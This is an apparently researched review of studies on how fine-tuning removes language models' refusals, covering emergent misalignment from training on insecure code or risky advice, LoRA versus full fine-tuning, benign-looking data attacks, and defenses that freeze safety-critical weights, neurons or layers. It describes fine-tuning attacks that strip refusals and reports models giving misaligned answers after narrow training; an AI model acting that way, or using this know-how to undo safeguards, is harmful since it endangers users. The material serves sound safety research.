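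Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, re-ran that experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, freezing the base weights and training adapters on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, sampled 50 answers to each, and had a judge model rate the answers for alignment and coherence. Misaligned answers increased sharply with the rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices. They saw no strong change on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, so counting refusals would have missed most of the effect of the fine-tuning.

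Other results from Rao and colleagues make the effect look less orderly than earlier reports suggested. About 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to cure the model, and further risky examples no longer misaligned it, but the safe answers in this data were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, retraining the cured model on risky advice misaligned it again. They conclude that surface features of the data drive much of the effect.

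In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that smaller adapters did more damage of this kind in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, even though a smaller adapter leaves training less room to change the model. They trained the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and asked it the same kind of unrelated questions, with 800 answers per adapter.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Insecure code written |
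|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The rank-1 adapter had the fewest trainable parameters and produced the most misaligned answers. The highest-rank adapter learned more of the narrow behavior in the training data and less of the general misalignment. In a separate comparison over repeated runs, 3.4% of answers were misaligned with rank-32 adapters, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning.

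Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too few directions to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a malicious persona already in the model, which also writes somewhat insecure code. Their activation measurements fit this account. Drake and Eberstadt compared the overall shift from fine-tuning with a direction in the residual stream that separates misaligned from aligned answers. The cosine between the two, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.17 at rank 1 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. Neither figure is large, but random directions gave about zero.

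Qwen2.5-7B and 14B showed no such peak at rank 1, and their rates stayed at or below about 2% for every adapter, so the result doesn't support full fine-tuning in general. The training data mattered more than the method. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32B model on harmful medical advice, 22% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 1% after good medical advice. They tried several learning rates (the step size of training) and training lengths for full fine-tuning on insecure code, but the rank-32 adapters in the main comparison all used one learning rate, half that of the main full fine-tuning runs. A different rate might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

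### Forgetting under LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA might plausibly protect refusals when the fine-tuning data are harmless. Many developers believe that it forgets less than full fine-tuning, and decent evidence supports this, though most of it is about general ability.

Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had not had safety training. They first searched for a good learning rate for each method, then trained on programming or mathematics and measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming instructions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.414 and a rank-64 LoRA model 0.509. The gap was smaller after training on mathematics instructions, when the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.559 and a rank-256 LoRA model 0.567.

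LoRA forgot less on programming partly because it had learned less. The rank-64 model solved 41.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, after four passes over the data, whereas full fine-tuning solved 49.7% after eight. A fair comparison needs models that are equally good at the new task. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less, so learning less doesn't fully explain its advantage on programming. On mathematics, full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

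Shuttleworth and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base, an older model, using six classification tasks where both methods reached the same accuracy. LoRA again forgot less, measured by how well the model still predicted text from its original training. But with some choices of learning rate and $\alpha$, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at nearly identical task accuracy.

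Shuttleworth and colleagues also compared each matrix's singular vectors, the directions that go with its singular values, before and after training. Full fine-tuning changed every entry a little, but the ten strongest directions nearly always remained recognizable. LoRA often added strong new directions, which they call intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the old ones. In Llama-2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to at least 256 but were absent in a rank-2048 model trained on mathematics.

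Shrinking the intruder dimensions after training made the models better at predicting their original training text and hardly affected their performance on the new task, which is good evidence that these dimensions cause forgetting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained LoRA models on several tasks in a row, these dimensions accumulated and the models tended to do worse on the earlier tasks. A provider who keeps merging adapters into the same model might have this problem, even though each run freezes the weights it starts from.

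Later results are just as mixed. In *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA caused slightly more forgetting than full fine-tuning on one task, at almost identical accuracy (a forgetting score of 6.62 against 5.30). On another task, the model trained with LoRA learned better and forgot less (0.43 against 2.69). In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), models trained with plain LoRA lost a substantial part of their earlier ability until the researchers added a penalty on changes that mattered to the old tasks.

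These measurements of forgetting don't include refusals, so they can't show whether LoRA preserves safety behavior. Lermen and colleagues' model kept its common sense but lost its refusals.

### Refusals under LoRA and full fine-tuning

Models became safer after LoRA training on harmless data in one study and less safe in another. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before such training and 95% afterward. In *RefusalGuard*, models became substantially less safe after plain LoRA training on mathematics.

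Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used low-rank adapters in all their runs, which covered four models and four adapter settings. Training Llama-3.2-1B on yes-or-no reading questions raised its rate of harmful answers from 9.4% to 17.1%. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on science questions with worked answers, its accuracy rose from 48% to 74% and its harmful rate fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. Safety generally got worse in the first one or two passes over the data and recovered in later ones, so a comparison that stops every run after one pass may measure the models when they are least safe.

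These runs did not include fully fine-tuned models for comparison. Two other studies directly compared the safety of LoRA and full fine-tuning, and LoRA was less safe in both. The first, *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), used LLaVA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which answer questions about images. Their ordinary training data contained some harmful samples. Attacks consistently succeeded more often against the LoRA versions than against fully fine-tuned versions trained on the same data, although helpfulness was comparable. When the researchers removed the harmful samples and retrained the models, the two methods gave similar results. They suspect that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, including harmful ones.

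The second comparison comes from an attack on Llama-3.1-8B that used training data designed to weaken refusals, though every example looked harmless. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded 63.3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 84.6% after LoRA. An older attack of the same general kind succeeded 3.7% of the time after full fine-tuning and 10.0% after LoRA. Training fewer parameters therefore does not protect against such data. The results are weaker evidence that LoRA is inherently less safe, because the LoRA models may have learned the attackers' data more thoroughly.

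Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning are hard to interpret because LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate. *Decoupling Safety* used a rate ten times as high for LoRA, because high rates caused forgetting in full fine-tuning and low rates made LoRA learn slowly. Using the same rate for both methods therefore doesn't make the comparison fair, and if the rates differ, readers need to know how they were chosen.

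*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how much a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning can depend on the learning rate. The researchers trained a model to label prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 runs per method. In the first test, full fine-tuning led by about two percentage points, but the result was inconclusive. They then selected a learning rate for each method on separate validation data and repeated the test. LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, which made them equivalent within a one-point margin. Labeling prompts is a different task from refusing them, but poorly chosen learning rates could distort a safety comparison in the same way.

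Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, which contains nothing harmful. They then measured how far each model's activations had moved back toward those of the pretrained model, before alignment. The activations moved in almost the same direction for LoRA and full fine-tuning and for both kinds of code, with a cosine of about −0.75 to −0.80 along the axis from the pretrained to the aligned model. Full fine-tuning moved them roughly twice as far overall, which gives some support to the idea that LoRA disturbs an aligned model less. However, the fully fine-tuned models that had moved furthest gave almost no misaligned answers, so distance along this axis predicts behavior poorly.

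A convincing test would tune each method separately on the new task, pick models with equal accuracy on it, and then count refusals over several runs and training lengths. The LLaVA comparison comes closest, since it used the same data for both methods and found similar helpfulness. After the researchers removed the harmful samples, neither method had a clear advantage. There is therefore little reason to choose LoRA over full fine-tuning to preserve refusals when the training data are harmless. If some of the data weaken refusals, LoRA may well be the worse choice. Because plain adapters don't protect refusals, *Safe LoRA* (2024) and related methods limit what an adapter can change.

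### The "safety sandbox" claim

Nair and Tao (2026) make a stronger claim for LoRA in *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, a paper about very small models. They argue that full fine-tuning overwrites the parts of a model that hold its safety training, and that adapters preserve those parts because the original weights stay frozen. They call adapters a "safety sandbox" and consider them mandatory for small aligned models in regulated industries such as finance and health care.

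Their evidence comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 math problems from the OrcaMath collection, then tested it on other OrcaMath problems and three other sets of math problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on OrcaMath and two of the other sets.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrcaMath | 25.00 | 35.60 | 36.00 |
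| GSM8K | 35.63 | 38.59 | 39.27 |
| SVAMP | 2.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

None of Nair and Tao's tests measured refusals or harmful answers. They describe the zero on SVAMP as a collapse of safety alignment, but SVAMP consists of short arithmetic word problems with tricky phrasing. One example in the paper asks how many of 23 chocolates are milk chocolate if 12 are dark, and a wrong answer has nothing to do with refusing harmful requests.

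The collapse is slight even as a result about mathematics. The model got only 2.33% of the SVAMP problems right before fine-tuning, and LoRA also lost more than half of that. The three SVAMP scores are consistent with the model solving seven, none and three of 300 problems. The model solved over a third of the multi-step problems in GSM8K but almost none of these simpler ones, which suggests trouble with the answer format or the scoring. The learning rate for LoRA was ten times that for full fine-tuning, and Nair and Tao say this is because adapters need larger steps. The two methods still reached similar accuracy on OrcaMath and GSM8K, so they are roughly matched on the task itself.

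The theoretical argument has a gap as well. Nair and Tao write that LoRA keeps the model close to its old weights because the size of the change is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{r} \, \|B\| \, \|A\|$$

where $\|B\|$ and $\|A\|$ measure the sizes of the two matrices. The inequality is correct, but nothing in plain LoRA stops $A$ and $B$ from growing during training, so it doesn't set the kind of fixed limit that Chen and colleagues' guarantee needs. Nair and Tao also say that full fine-tuning pushes a model into "intruder dimensions" and that LoRA keeps it out of them. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' measurements, which rest on a precise definition of the term, it was LoRA that introduced the intruders, and full fine-tuning almost never did.

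## Freezing individual safety-critical weights

LoRA freezes all of a model's original weights. A more selective approach is to freeze only the weights the model needs in order to refuse, and train the rest. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find these weights in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Llama-2-13b-Chat, then tested whether freezing them preserves refusals. Later researchers have mostly built on this method or compared their own with it.

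### How to find safety-critical weights

The method needs two sets of prompts with answers. The safety set pairs harmful instructions from AdvBench with refusals that Llama-2-7b-Chat had written itself. The utility set comes from Alpaca, minus anything related to safety. Wei and colleagues drew 128 pairs from each set and scored the entries of the model's weight matrices with SNIP, a formula that other researchers had devised for pruning (deleting weights to make a network smaller):

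$$I(W_{ij}) = \underset{x \sim D}{\mathbb{E}} \left| \, W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

Here $D$ is one of the two sets, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its examples, and $L(x)$ is the loss that fine-tuning would minimize on example $x$. The derivative is the slope of that loss with respect to the weight. Setting a weight to zero changes it by $-W_{ij}$, so the weight times the slope gives a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change. For example, a weight of 2 with a slope of 0.1 scores 0.2.

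A weight with a high safety score can also matter for other tasks. When Wei and colleagues removed the highest-scoring weights from Llama-2-7b-Chat, the model stopped refusing requests, but its average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and comprehension also fell from 58% to about 35%. Guessing would get about 37.5%, because three of the tests offer two choices and three offer four. To refuse a request, a model has to understand it and write a sentence, and the weights it needs for that matter for other tasks too.

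Wei and colleagues therefore subtracted one set of weights from the other. In each row of each matrix, they took the top $q$% of entries by safety score and dropped any that were also in the top $p$% by utility score:

$$S(p, q) = S^{s}(q) - S^{u}(p)$$

With both cutoffs at 5%, about half of the top safety weights dropped out, leaving 2.41% of all weights as the safety-critical ones. Wei and colleagues call these neurons, but each is a single matrix entry, and a neuron in the usual sense has thousands.

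Setting that 2.41% to zero raised attack success from 0% to 92%, while average accuracy fell from 58% to 51%. The model lost about a third of its accuracy above the level of guessing, which is moderate damage to its general ability. In the 13-billion-parameter model, removing 1.72% of the weights raised attack success to 96%. Removing less than 1% from the smaller model left most ordinary refusals in place, but the model complied with nearly all harmful prompts that carried an adversarial suffix, a string of characters optimized to defeat refusals.

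They separated refusals from utility more cleanly by removing directions, or ranks, instead of individual weights. Each weight matrix in the smaller model has 4,096 ranks. Removing six that mattered for refusals but not for utility raised attack success to 71% without changing average accuracy. However, they had no easy way to freeze a direction with this method, so they tested freezing only on individual weights.

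These experiments show that refusals in the two Llama models depended on a small and partly separate set of weights. Refusals are only one part of safety, though. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate safety, argues that results like these support the idea that some refusal behavior is modular, but don't show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of the model.

### The freezing test

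If so few weights are essential for refusals, freezing them might be a simple defense. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores, this time including those that also mattered for utility, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. They then measured attack success on 100 AdvBench prompts by phrase matching.

| Share of the model's weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
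|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The odd percentages would result from freezing the top 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70% of the scored weights, if those weights make up about 96% of the model. The last row therefore describes freezing about two-thirds of the network, far more than the 3% that seemed essential for refusals. This cut attack success by more than half after ten fine-tuning examples, but preserved only five refusals out of a hundred after a hundred examples.

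The 9.61% row is the strongest evidence against the idea that freezing safety-critical weights preserves safety. If Wei and colleagues ranked the weights the same way in both experiments, the frozen 9.61% must include the 2.41% whose removal had ended nearly all refusals. Freezing those weights, along with several times as many others, made practically no difference for any amount of training data.

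The improvement in the ten-example column may have occurred simply because a model with two-thirds of its weights frozen learns less from ten examples, and so loses less of its safety behavior. Wei and colleagues didn't report how well the frozen models learned from Alpaca, and they didn't run a control that froze the same number of randomly chosen weights. Phrase matching may also have exaggerated the losses in every column.

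### Why a necessary weight may not protect refusals

Removing a weight tests whether the model can still refuse without it, with all other weights unchanged. Freezing the weight protects refusals only if no change to the other weights can end them, which is a much stronger condition. Freezing a weight that the model needs in order to refuse may therefore not preserve refusals during fine-tuning.

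The three-number model from earlier, which refuses whenever $s = 4h - 2 + v$ is above 0, shows how SNIP can pick a necessary weight and miss a dangerous one. The detector output $h$ is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and $v$ starts at 0. For a harmful prompt, the model refuses with probability 0.88, so the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ has size $1 - 0.88 = 0.12$. The SNIP scores on the safety set are then

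$$I(4) = |4 \times 0.12| = 0.48, \qquad I(v) = |0 \times 0.12| = 0$$

On harmless prompts $h$ is 0, so the weight 4 has no effect and its utility score is 0. By these scores, it is a perfect safety-critical weight, and removing it would end all refusals because $s$ would be −2 for every prompt. A developer who relied on the scores would freeze this weight and leave $v$ trainable, but training removed every refusal in that setup.

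The same can happen in a real network. SNIP multiplies the slope by the weight's current value, so a weight close to zero gets a low score even when the slope is steep. Gradient descent follows the slope, so it can still move such a weight a long way. SNIP measures the effect of removing a weight, but a defender needs to know what training could do by changing the unfrozen weights.

Wei and colleagues also distinguished information about harm from the weights that refusals depend on. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7b-Chat (several heads work in parallel in each attention part). For around half of the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the most accurate heads was less effective at ending refusals than removing the safety-critical weights, for the same loss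 of general ability. Information about harm is spread widely through the network, and its location makes it hard to tell which weights training could use to change the response.

### The alternative-pathways hypothesis

Wei and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning creates new routes through the network that bypass the frozen safety mechanism. They took the idea from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of GPT-2, an early language model. The study concluded that after being trained to avoid toxic text, the model kept the ability to write it but had learned to bypass the regions that produced it. If safety training can bypass those regions, later fine-tuning might be able to bypass safety mechanisms in the same way.

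By itself, the freezing test shows that changes to other weights caused the lost refusals. The more specific hypothesis is that those changes form a distinct new route. But those changes might instead alter the activations that reach the frozen weights, so that the old mechanism still works but gets the wrong input. The attack success rates in the table can't distinguish these possibilities.

Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, tried to test the hypothesis directly. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one pass over 100 harmful examples, and found that training in one language weakened refusals in all the others they tested. To explain this, they scored each weight by how much its change during fine-tuning had contributed to harmful answers:

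$$\text{score}_j = \underset{x \sim D}{\mathbb{E}} \left| \left(\theta_j^{\text{tuned}} - \theta_j^{\text{aligned}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j} \right|$$

This score is SNIP with the weight's change in place of its value, and $D$ now contains harmful requests with compliant answers. They computed the scores separately for several languages and kept the weights that ranked in the top 20% in every language. Their reported overlap figures imply that this shared set held about 9% of the scored weights for Qwen-2 fine-tuned on English data and nearly 20% for Llama-3.1.

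Poppi and colleagues then froze the shared set in the original aligned model and fine-tuned the model again on the harmful data with the same settings. They scored the weights of the newly damaged model and again kept those that ranked high in every language. They argued that, if the hypothesis is right, the new set should have no weights in common with the frozen one, and copying the new set's values into the aligned model should make that model harmful. They report that both predictions held and conclude that this confirms the hypothesis.

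The first result is not evidence for the hypothesis, because it follows from the formula. A frozen weight hasn't changed, so the bracket is zero and the score is zero, whatever the weight does in the network. The new set therefore could not have overlapped with the frozen one, and the reported overlap would have been exactly 0.0 even if the hypothesis were false.

Two separate sets of weight changes can each remove many of the same model's refusals, so freezing one set does not block the other. On English test prompts, the aligned Qwen-2 gave no harmful answers, while the fully fine-tuned model gave them 50.8% of the time. Poppi and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models both flagged it, which is stricter than phrase matching. Copying the first set of changed weights into the aligned model raised the rate to 31.7%, and copying the second set, which shared no weights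 with the first, raised it to 30.5%. The second set produced a lower rate than the first in Arabic (17.5% against 23.8%) and a slightly higher one in Bengali (30.8% against 29.8%).

It is less clear whether training built the second route because the first was blocked. The weights in the second set were also free to change in the first run, and may already have moved in a harmful direction there, with scores just too low to make the list. Copying the same weights from the first damaged model would have settled this, but Poppi and colleagues don't report that test. They also don't report how harmful the whole model became when they trained it with the freeze in place, so their results don't show how much protection the freeze gave. Nor do they report a control for the second set like the one for the first, where copying over weights selected with harmless examples left the model safe.

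Lee and colleagues found that damage appeared in layers that were still trainable, which is broadly consistent with the results for single weights.

A frozen set may also go out of date. Developers choose it by measuring the aligned model before fine-tuning, but how much each weight matters to safety depends on the other weights, and the unfrozen ones keep changing. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, recalculated the directions in weight space that most affected safety as fine-tuning went on, and found that they stayed stable over several training steps and then gradually shifted. The study measured directions, not individual weights, but the result is a reason to doubt that a list made before fine-tuning stays accurate through a long training run.

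### The case that freezing works

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They hypothesize that a model able to carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge it needs, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between complying and refusing, along with a few standard ways to refuse. Such a simple task should need few parts of the network, and protecting those parts should preserve the safety behavior.

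They looked for these parts among whole neurons and channels, which they call units, and argued that Wei and colleagues had searched at too fine a scale. Their importance score for unit $j$ is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(x_{n,j} - \bar{x}_j\right)^2 \cdot \lVert W_{:,j} \rVert^2$$

where $x_{n,j}$ is the unit's activation on example $n$, $\bar{x}_j$ is its average over the $N$ examples, and $W_{:,j}$ is the column of weights through which the unit affects the next step of the computation. A unit counts as important if its activation varies a lot and later weights amplify it. Li and Kim calculated the score on safety data and on utility data, then compared units across the whole model instead of row by row.

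They sorted the units of Llama-2-7b-Chat into four groups. Exclusive safety units made up 1.3%, exclusive utility units 13.3%, and redundant units, which mattered for neither, 14.8%. The remaining units, about 71%, were complex units that served both purposes. Removing only the exclusive safety units raised attack success from 18% to 84% without a system prompt, and from 3% to 19% with one. Average accuracy on general tests fell by little more than one percentage point. When they fine-tuned the same model on Dolly, more than 65% of the exclusive safety units moved into other groups, which suggested that freezing them might preserve the model's safety.

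Li and Kim tested two freezes, both of which covered the exclusive safety units. The smaller one also covered the most safety-relevant complex units, for a total of about 7.5% of all units. The larger one also covered every complex unit, for a total of about 72% of the units in Llama-2-7b-Chat and 87% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives attack success on AdvBench, scored by phrase matching as in Wei and colleagues' test.

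| Model and fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Small freeze | Large freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.2% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.2% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 1.5% | 14.2% | 11.2% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 1.5% | 61.2% | 51.4% | 40.6% |

Freezing helped in every row, and the ordering was the same with other judges and prompts. On the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, GPT-4 gave its worst rating to 16.1% of answers from Llama-2-7b-Chat after ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca. The small freeze lowered this to 7.2% and the large one to 4.5%. Li and Kim also addressed a weakness in Wei and colleagues' test by training the frozen models for twice as many passes over the data, until their training loss was no higher than that of the unfrozen models. The frozen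 models therefore didn't stay safer just by learning less.

The benefit was much smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the newer model. On Alpaca, the small freeze prevented about a quarter of the rise in attack success. On Dolly, even the large freeze left attack success above 40%. Li and Kim had also frozen the first 12 transformer layers of this model to save computing resources, so these rows don't isolate the effect of freezing the selected units.

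NC State's *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses* announces the 2026 conference version of the work. It quotes Li as saying that freezing the safety neurons "allows the model to retain the safety characteristics of the original model". The 2024 figures support a weaker claim, since Llama-2-7b-Chat with the small freeze still gave the worst kind of answer 7.2% of the time after training on Alpaca, compared with 0.3% before.

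### Comparing the two results

Li and Kim attribute their success to freezing whole neurons instead of single weights. They point out that Wei and colleagues' freeze failed after only 50 Alpaca examples, whereas theirs held up after training on all 52,000. But the unfrozen models in the two studies differ just as much, and the choice of frozen units can't explain that difference. Wei and colleagues' unfrozen Llama-2-7b-Chat reached 94% attack success after 100 Alpaca examples, while Li and Kim's reached only 5.3% after all 52,000, on prompts from the same benchmark and with the same kind of scoring. The difference is probably due to the training settings, which made Wei and colleagues' runs far harder to defend against.

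On this reading, the two results conflict less than they seem to. Freezing helped when the unprotected model had lost few refusals, namely in the mildest of Wei and colleagues' runs and in all of Li and Kim's runs with Llama-2. It helped much less when the unprotected model had lost most of its refusals, namely in Wei and colleagues' longer runs and in Li and Kim's run with Llama-3 and Dolly. Freezing whole neurons may still work better than freezing single weights, but showing this would require testing both on the same model, with the same data and training settings.

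Neither study shows that the benefit came from the choice of which parts to freeze. Li and Kim tried to rule out the possibility that any restriction on training would have worked equally well by comparing their method with LoRA and two other methods that leave the original weights unchanged. After training on Alpaca, models trained with those three methods gave the worst kind of answer about 25 or 26% of the time, compared with 16.1% for full fine-tuning. But an adapter can change what a whole layer computes, so this comparison doesn't show what freezing a different 7.5% of the units would do. A fair control would freeze the same number of units chosen at random. Li and Kim did find that freezing more of the complex units preserved more refusals, with the gains leveling off once the share reached about 9%.

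The tests also leave out the situations in which a provider would most need a defense. Wei and colleagues and Li and Kim trained only on Alpaca and Dolly, so their fine-tuning data included no harmful examples. Poppi and colleagues used 100 harmful examples, but they measured copied sets of weights, not the protection that freezing gave. None of the three studies tested an attacker who knew which weights were frozen and chose data or settings to get around the freeze. The existing evidence therefore supports freezing selected neurons to reduce accidental damage from mild fine-tuning on harmless data, but gives no reason to rely on it against harmful data.

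### Newer ways to use the same weights

Some newer methods also protect a set of parameters but choose it differently. SPA, for example, freezes safety-critical structures during fine-tuning and selects them with a measure called ESI, which traces a safety judge's rating of the model's answers back to individual parameters. This avoids one weakness of SNIP on refusals, since the judge rates what the model writes rather than the probability of a particular refusal. Qi, Wang and colleagues object that freezing these structures is too restrictive, because some of the changes a new task would make to them improve safety.

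*Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lets training change the safety neurons and repairs them afterward. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on Alpaca, then looked for neurons that were important on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. For those neurons, they adjusted the adapter weights toward the direction in which alignment had moved the model. Editing 5.38% of the parameters lowered attack success from 55% to 14%, again measured by phrase matching. When the model was fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics instead, the same repair lowered attack success only from 58% to 45%, and mathematics accuracy fell from 54.2% to 53.2%. They didn't compare this with freezing the same neurons, but their result shows that identifying safety neurons can be useful even if freezing them doesn't preserve safety.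 The repair requires both the aligned model and its unaligned base version, which developers of open models often publish together.

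## Freezing a band of layers: the safety-layers claim

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) claims that an aligned model relies on a few consecutive layers near its middle to recognize harmful requests. Its defense, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), freezes these "safety layers" and trains the rest, whereas Wei and colleagues and Li and Kim froze weights or neurons scattered across the whole network. SPPFT preserved far more refusals than freezing single weights did. However, a second team almost completely preserved the refusals of one of the same models by freezing its bottom layers, even though Li, Yao and colleagues had found that freezing those layers did not help.

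### How to locate the band

Li and colleagues studied four aligned models: Google's gemma-2b-it, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They placed every prompt in the same template, a fixed text with a slot for the user's request. The template ends with a colon, so the last token and the vector that enters the first layer at that position are the same for every prompt. The vectors for two prompts can therefore differ at that position only after the layers add information about the request. The model also uses the vector at that position to choose the first word of its answer.

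They recorded this vector after every layer for 100 normal and 100 malicious prompts, then compared prompts in 500 random draws. For each layer $k$ they calculated

$$g_k = \text{avg}\left[\angle(v_n^k,\, v_m^k) - \angle(v_n^k,\, v_{n'}^k)\right]$$

where $v_n^k$ and $v_{n'}^k$ are the vectors for two normal prompts, $v_m^k$ is the vector for a malicious one, and $\angle$ is the angle between two vectors. If two normal prompts are typically 30° apart at some layer, and a normal and a malicious prompt are 45° apart, the gap $g_k$ is 15°.

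The gap was close to zero in the first few layers, widened quickly partway through the network and then leveled off. The initial estimate of the safety layers runs from the layer where the gap starts to widen to the layer where it first levels off.

Li and colleagues saw no such gap in the pretrained versions of three of the models (Phi-3's developer had not released one), and concluded that alignment creates the safety layers. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a pretrained model might represent harmfulness without showing a gap. The angle between two whole vectors can hide a difference confined to a few directions.

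The angles also locate the band only roughly, so Li and colleagues refined its edges by multiplying all the weights in a candidate band by a constant $\alpha$ slightly above 1, which makes those layers contribute more to the residual stream. If the band drives refusals, the model should refuse more often. Scaling layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2 reduced the number of malicious prompts it tended to answer from 29 to 9. But scaling layers 6 to 12 also gave 9, so Li and colleagues couldn't tell from malicious prompts whether layer 6 belonged in the band.

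Over-refusal was more sensitive. Li and colleagues collected 721 harmless prompts containing dangerous-sounding verbs. The unmodified Llama-2-7b-chat refused 169 of them. They then moved one edge of the scaled band at a time and kept the position that produced the most refusals. The table shows this search for Llama-2-7b-chat with $\alpha = 1.15$. The layer numbers start at 0.

| Moving the upper edge | Harmless prompts refused | Moving the lower edge | Harmless prompts refused |
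|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 187 | 8–14 | 263 |
| 9–13 | 227 | 7–14 | 268 |
| **9–14** | **237** | **6–14** | **297** |
| 9–15 | 218 | 5–14 | 189 |
| 9–16 | 219 | 4–14 | 202 |

The resulting band is layers 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini, all of which have 32 layers. In gemma-2b-it, which has 18 layers, the band is layers 6 to 11.

The edges depend partly on the choice of $\alpha$. Li and colleagues found the same band in Phi-3-mini whether they strengthened the layers ($\alpha = 1.2$) or weakened them ($\alpha = 0.8$, where the band is the one with the fewest refusals). But with $\alpha = 1.05$, the counts for four possible upper edges in Llama-2-7b-chat all fell between 183 and 187, too close to choose between. With $\alpha = 1.5$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered a harmless question with repetitive nonsense.

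It is also unclear why the count falls when the scaled band grows too wide. Li and colleagues argue that including an unrelated layer dilutes the influence of the safety layers. But adding layer 5 to the band in Llama-2-7b-chat cut the count from 297 to 189. A drop that large could instead mean that strengthening layer 5 disturbs the input to the layers above it.

Other search methods give different locations. Zhao and colleagues removed layers and measured how much safety the model lost, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting range for Llama-2-Chat is entirely different from their own. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used the scaling and over-refusal test on one layer at a time and chose layer 13 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, just above the published band. They started at layer 11, so their search could not have picked most of the band.

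### Results of SPPFT

For the main tests, Li and colleagues drew training data from a public collection of financial and general conversations. They trained each model for three passes and measured its harmful rate, the share of the 520 AdvBench prompts it answered. The table gives the results after training on 1,000 harmless examples. The last column shows the results of freezing the same share of the model as SPPFT does, but as individual weights selected by Wei and colleagues' method.

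| Model | Before fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | SPPFT | Single weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.77% | 44.42% | 9.62% | 43.65% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 1.35% | 10.58% | 2.88% | 12.69% |
| gemma-2b-it | 3.27% | 18.27% | 5.58% | 17.69% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 0.77% | 40.00% | 7.12% | 38.46% |

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPFT prevented about nine-tenths of the rise in harmfulness. GPT-4's harmfulness ratings were also lower with SPPFT, averaging 1.21 out of 5, compared with 2.41 after full fine-tuning.

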